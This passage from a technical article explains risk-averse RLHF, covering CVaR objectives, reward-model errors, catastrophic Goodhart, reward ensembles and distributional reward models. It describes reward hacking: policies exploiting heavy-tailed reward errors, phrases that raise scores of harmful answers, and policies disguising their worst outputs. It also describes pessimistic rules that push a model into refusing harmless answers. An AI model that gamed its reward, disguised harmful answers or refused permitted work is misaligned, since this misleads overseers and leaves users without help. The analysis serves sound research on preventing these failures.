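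### Catastrophes that score well

Return to the three completions with reference probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1. Suppose the rarest one is a catastrophe and the reward model overrates it. With β = 1 and α = 0.01, the exact optima write it this often:

| Objective | Scored −1 | Scored 0.9 | Scored 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 960 |
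| CVaR | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 900 |

If the reward model gives the catastrophic completion a score of 1, both objectives make it slightly more common than its rate of 1 in 1,000 under the reference model. CVaR increases it a little more because it removes the middling completion entirely and redistributes its probability to the other two.

The middle column shows an advantage of CVaR. A catastrophe that scores 0.9 is only 0.1 below the threshold b = 1, but dividing this gap by α turns it into a factor of $e^{-10}$. CVaR needs only a score below b, whereas the average objective needs a score that reflects how severe the harm is. This advantage depends on b. With β = 10, the best threshold is 0.5, so a catastrophe that scores 0.9 is above the threshold and keeps its reference probability.

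Standard reward-model training can overrate a catastrophic output even with unlimited data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Suppose that, for the earlier request for the maximum dose of a medicine, 95% of labellers imagine a nurse and prefer the detailed answer, while 5% imagine someone in danger and prefer the guarded one. If these are the only two answers, the Bradley–Terry fit scores the detailed answer log 19, or about 2.9 points, higher. The gap would be the same whether the detailed answer led to annoyance or death in the other 5% of cases.

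More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of training ranks completions by their average probability of winning a comparison, a voting rule known as the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

To see how often the error occurs, they paired a safe response with a harmful one for each jailbreak prompt in a set. A reward model trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. Training on the helpfulness comparisons alone raised this to 52.4%, and training on the harmlessness comparisons alone lowered it to 3.7%. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

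Reward models from 2024 did better on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of paired responses. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) compares several of them. The three with 8 billion parameters scored between 87.8 and 92.2 out of 100 in the safety category, so they still ranked roughly one pair in ten wrongly. These scores cover harms common enough for researchers to collect in pairs. The error rate on a rare, severe harm missing from both the training data and the benchmark could be much higher without affecting these scores.

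### Harmless text in the low tail

Zero-mean noise in the scores leaves their average unchanged but distorts the tail, because choosing the lowest scores also selects for negative errors. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and both have a standard normal distribution. The worst 1% of completions by score then average −3.77 in score but only −1.88 in true quality, so half of their apparent badness is error. A perfect scorer would select completions with an average quality of −2.67. Only about 27% of the completions that the noisy scorer selects are among the true worst 1%.

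Lowering α does not help in this example, since error makes up half of the average at every level. It can make the problem much worse if large errors are more common than large differences in quality. Suppose quality is still standard normal, but the scorer is accurate except for a malfunction that subtracts 20 points from one random completion in a thousand. At α = 0.001, the tail consists almost entirely of malfunctions, and its average true quality is zero. At α = 0.1, malfunctions make up only 1% of the tail but still account for more than a quarter of the shortfall that weights the CVaR gradient.

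Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for high scores, which applies to low scores by symmetry. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the completions with the most extreme scores approaches the average quality of all completions. A developer needs a small α to reach rare failures, and therefore also needs a very reliable scorer.

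A reward-model malfunction and policy A's one-in-a-thousand disaster can both produce a very low score, so we can't tell them apart by score alone. DVPO narrows the critic's lower tail to limit the damage from noisy rewards, which suppresses both kinds of low score. Training against malfunctions mostly wastes effort and makes some harmless answers rarer, but if training ignores a disaster, the policy can still produce it.

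Some evidence suggests that a reward model's lowest scores can be fairly reliable on an easy task. Among the review openings in their test set that their sentiment classifier scored below −2.8, Chaudhary and colleagues counted 1,806 from negative reviews and only 16 from positive ones. One of the 16 begins by saying that the film sounds incredibly boring on paper, so the low score was reasonable for the opening, even though the full review was labelled positive. However, these are prompts rather than completions, and sentiment is much easier to recognise than dangerous advice.

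Zhao and colleagues found that general reward models also tended to give low scores to nonsense and irrelevant text. They inspected completions by hand and set their cut-off low enough that most of the text below it was egregiously bad, accepting that they would miss some bad completions. CVaR with a fixed α doesn't allow this adjustment, because its threshold is the α-quantile of the reward, and any nonsense that scores below it enters the tail.

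### Catastrophic Goodhart

A third kind of error inflates scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and the KL penalty is supposed to limit this effect. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail if the reference model's scores have a heavy upper tail, which means that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Their construction changes the reference model as follows:

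1. Choose a constant c and a very high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of all completions that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities.
3. Multiply the probabilities of all other completions by one common factor, so that everything sums to one.

Moving a probability of c/t to scores above t raises the average by about c or more. The KL divergence from the reference model is approximately

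$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(R>t)},$$

which approaches zero as t grows, because for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t. The policy can therefore gain any average score it likes at almost no KL cost. If the high scores come from error and true quality has a light tail, the policy is no better than the reference model, because nearly all of its completions are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

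Suppose the reference model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for large t. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, one completion in a thousand scores above 10,000. The average rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is only about 0.02. Raising t to 1,000,000 keeps the gain at 10 or more and lowers the KL divergence to 0.0003. If the scores were standard normal, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. A heavy tail also makes the normaliser Z(x) of the average-reward optimum infinite, so the closed-form solution no longer exists.

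This construction barely raises CVaR. The completions below t keep their relative probabilities, so the worst 1% under the new policy are the worst 1.001% under the old one. If the lower tail of the scores is roughly standard normal, CVaR at α = 0.01 rises by about 0.0003. With β = 1, the KL penalty is about 60 times as large as this gain, so the change isn't worthwhile.

### Exploits that work on most completions

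The protection disappears if the policy can use the exploit nearly every time. The table continues the example with t = 10,000 and the same normal low end:

| Share of completions that score above 10,000 | Gain in average score | Gain in CVaR, α = 0.01 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | at least 10 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Half | at least 5,000 | 0.24 | 13 |
| All | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 28 |

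If a policy exploits the reward model in every answer, its CVaR is as inflated as its average reward, because its worst 1% contains no ordinary completions. A policy that does this in only half of its answers still has ordinary completions in its worst 1%. Ordinary training can reach a KL divergence of 28. Some PPO runs in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went beyond 150.

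The KL-penalised CVaR objective therefore has no upper limit under a heavy upper tail either. A policy that always scores above t can have a value of at least $t-\beta\log(1/P_{\mathrm{ref}}(R>t))$, which grows without bound as t rises. This happens because the search over b lets the threshold rise with the inflated scores. If a developer fixes b in advance, the transformed reward $R_b$ cannot exceed b. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that clipping can remove the incentive to take huge losses seriously. A fixed b avoids that drawback because it caps only the high scores.

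A fixed threshold b still does not stop an exploit that raises the scores of bad completions up to b. Suppose a reassuring phrase adds 3 points to a completion's score without making it any safer. If the phrase works on every completion, it raises both the average and CVaR by 3. If it works only on the worst 1% of completions, the average rises by 0.03, while CVaR at α = 0.01 can rise by as much as 3. So the incentive to find phrases that disguise harmful answers is up to 1/α times as strong under CVaR as under the average.

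Chaudhary and colleagues checked for a crude exploit of this kind, in which the model responds to a negative film review by repeating a word such as "great". Their risk-averse models did not do this, and the models' text was about as varied as that of ordinary RLHF models. The check cannot rule out subtler ways of getting a high score from the classifier.

### Whether real scores have heavy tails

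Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and would gain only about 0.019 in average score. That is a small gain for such a large divergence, although a stronger search might find a sequence with a better trade-off.

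Light tails don't guarantee safety. Kwa and colleagues show that when quality and error both have light tails and are independent, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. But earlier experiments found that true quality eventually falls as training continues, even though open reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, because the features that inflate a score may also make the text worse. These tests also concern the upper tail, so they provide little evidence about how reliable the lowest scores are.

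### Randomness and ignorance

So far each completion has had a single score, and CVaR has accounted for randomness in which prompt arrives and which completion the policy samples. The reward of a given completion can also be uncertain. Its consequences may vary, as when the same medical answer helps a nurse but harms someone in danger. More labels would give a better estimate of this variation, called aleatoric uncertainty, but would not remove it. The reward model may also have been trained on too few similar texts to score the completion reliably. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels would reduce.

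Being cautious about an uncertain score has a stronger effect than being cautious about which completion the policy will sample. As shown earlier, with fixed scores and no KL penalty, the same completion of a prompt is best at every α. Replacing each completion's average score with a pessimistic one can change which completion is best.

### Reward ensembles

An ensemble estimates ignorance by training several reward models and comparing their scores. If the models disagree about a completion, the data probably do not settle how good it is. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance, where λ is a chosen weight. Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt, and λ = 0.5:

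| Answer | Five scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 3, 3, 3, 3, −5 | 1.4 | −5 | −3.72 |
| Guarded | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The detailed answer has the higher average, but the guarded one is better by both pessimistic rules.

To test the rules, Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, and in some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them. When they optimised against a single small reward model, the gold score typically rose at first and then fell while the small model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

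In the first experiment, the policy generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the best ensemble score. Neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

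Taking the minimum score helps with an overrated catastrophe only if at least one member of the ensemble scores it low. If five models each overrate a certain harm with probability 0.1, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in ten when they have all learned the same error from the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but some exploits survived because every member made similar errors. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The members in Coste and colleagues' experiments differed only in fine-tuning, which used the same data in a different order and a new output layer.

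Averaging scores handles noise in the low tail better than taking their minimum. Averaging five scores with independent errors makes low scores depend more on real badness and less on error. In the earlier normal example, it lowers the mean true quality of the outputs selected as the worst 1% from −1.88 to −2.43, close to the −2.67 of a perfect scorer. The minimum of five independent errors has more than twice the variance of their average. A developer worried about both problems could use the average to select the tail and disagreement among the scores as a separate warning.

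Ensembles also take more memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) uses uncertainty estimates that need less of both. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gets its estimates either from an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and uses them during policy training.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution and deriving one effective reward from it. One of its two derivations assumes that an adversary can shift this distribution subject to a KL penalty. The standard solution is the entropic risk described earlier, applied here to the possible scores of one completion. If those scores are normal with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic risk equals μ − κσ²/2, which is Coste and colleagues'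 variance rule with λ = κ/2. As κ grows, the entropic risk approaches the lowest possible score.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

Dorka's quantile reward model predicts a distribution directly. It uses quantile regression to predict 19 quantiles, between the 5% and 95% levels, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. A second network takes the prompt as input and assigns the attributes weights that sum to one. The final quantile at each level is the weighted sum of the attributes' quantiles at that level.

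This format limits what the model can represent about catastrophes. The lowest quantile is at 5%, so the quantiles don't show a 1% chance of severe harm. Every attribute runs from 0 to 1, so if the prompt gives safety a weight of 0.1, it can lower the final score by at most 0.1. The safety attribute also comes from labels that record only whether an answer is safe, so it contains no direct information about severity.

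For risk-aware training, Dorka uses the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted rewards r, where λ > 0 sets the degree of caution. For a single completion, this gives the same ranking as entropic risk. Because the policy update also averages over sampled completions, the objective discourages low rewards whether they come from unlucky samples or uncertain scores. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the lower quantiles of predicted reward ended higher than with ordinary training, while the expected reward was similar. The reward model used for training also produced these figures, which describe its predicted spread for typical answers. Dorka does not report how often either policy wrote a very bad answer.

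Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns a distribution from comparisons alone. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each completion, and models the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If people choose inconsistently between a completion and its rivals, the model can explain this with a large σ. A second version, called categorical, predicts probabilities for evenly spaced scores. Both versions can then rank completions by their 1% quantile. The table gives the results on the jailbreak pairs and on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness:

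| Reward model | Ranks by | Prefers the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking by the low quantile, since ranking by the mean of the predicted distribution was worse than the standard model. Harmful responses to jailbreaks tend to win comparisons of helpfulness and lose comparisons of harmlessness, so the model gives them a wide distribution with a low 1% quantile. The method depends on this disagreement in its training data, and nothing would widen the distribution for a harm that labellers all overlooked or never saw. The experiment also tested only how the reward models rank pairs, not how a policy trained on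 the low quantile would behave.

Neither method measures the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data. Dorka describes the quantile model as capturing aleatoric uncertainty, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that their distributions would stay wide even with infinite data. Either kind of model can predict a narrow but wrong distribution for a completion unlike those it was trained on.

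To make the predicted spread more reliable, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts quantiles and calibrates the interval between them on held-out data, so that it covers the true value with a chosen frequency. The method then uses the interval's width in GRPO to discourage reward hacking. Such calibration normally assumes that new completions resemble the held-out ones, but this becomes less true as the policy trains. A 99% interval may also miss the true value 1% of the time, and those misses could include every one-in-10,000 catastrophe.

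*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty-aware reward models using a metric that combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. It leaves out policy training so that the choice of training algorithm does not affect the comparison. Its results can help a developer choose a reward model, but they do not measure how much over-optimisation that model would prevent.

### When pessimism produces refusals

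A pessimistic rule changes the policy only if it lowers some completions' scores more than others. Refusals resemble one another, so a reward model can learn their value precisely. Useful answers on unfamiliar subjects vary more, so the model estimates their value less precisely and a pessimistic rule penalises them more heavily, even if they are harmless.

Suppose that a useful answer has a normal score distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and that a refusal has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1:

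| Ranking rule | Useful answer | Refusal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 0 | answer |
| 5% quantile | 0.36 | −0.16 | answer |
| 1% quantile | −0.33 | −0.23 | refusal |
| 1% quantile, after more labels halve the answer's standard deviation | 0.84 | −0.23 | answer |

If the spread comes from having too few labels, as in the last row, the refusal at the 1% level is merely evasive, and collecting more labels is better than staying cautious. If the spread comes from a real chance that the person asking is in danger, more labels will not reduce it. Caution may then be right, although a guarded answer may serve users better than a refusal, whether or not they are in danger.

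Coste and colleagues note that the minimum rule can reduce performance because it is conservative. By contrast, using the categorical model's 1% quantile did not reduce its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, so a pessimistic reward model can still be useful. A developer can check for evasiveness by measuring refusals and helpfulness on harmless but unusual prompts.

### Who scored the tail results

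A policy trained against a reward model tends to find completions that the model overrates. Scoring the trained policy with the same model therefore overstates the improvement, and this is especially true of the tail if the policy has learned to disguise its worst answers. Most of the tail results for language models have this weakness:

| Method | Tail result scored by | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
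| RA-RLHF (Chaudhary and colleagues) | training classifier | fluency and variety of the text |
| RePULSe (Zhao and colleagues) | training reward model | word list in the two-token test |
| Risk-conditioned model (Liu and colleagues) | training reward or cost model | win rates from a Gemma 4 judge |
| Quantile reward model (Dorka) | training reward model | none reported |
| RAD (Chittepu and colleagues) | training cost model | GPT-4o-mini on HarmBench |
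| RSA (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1, a separate judge | R-Judge benchmark |

Liu and colleagues added their judge to reduce this dependence. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored each answer's safety from 0 to 10, and they used the scores to compare other methods with the risk-conditioned version of Pythia-70M. On the harm task, the judge largely agreed with the cost model. At α = 0.2, the RA-RLHF model trained for that level had a slightly better cost score than the conditioned model and won 56.4% of comparisons against it. The best of the RA-RLHF models trained at other levels had a slightly worse cost score than the conditioned model and won 41.5%, and the untrained model won none.

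This agreement suggests that the improvements aren't just a quirk of the cost model. But a win rate doesn't measure the tail average, because it counts a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one. A model could win 60% of comparisons by half a point and still write the only dangerous answer in the test. The judge also assessed only the smallest of the three models that Liu and colleagues trained.

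As a better test, Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the lowest scores. Noise complicates this too, because the lowest scores will include some answers that a reviewer judged too harshly. Using one scorer to select the answers and another to rate them avoids this problem. In the normal example, the training scorer gives its worst 1% of answers an average score of −3.77. A second scorer with independent errors that average zero would give the same answers an average of −1.88, which is their true average quality.

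This two-step test shows whether the completions that the reward model scores low are really bad. It cannot find catastrophes that the reward model scores high, because those never enter the selection. To find them, the judge also has to score a large random sample of all completions.
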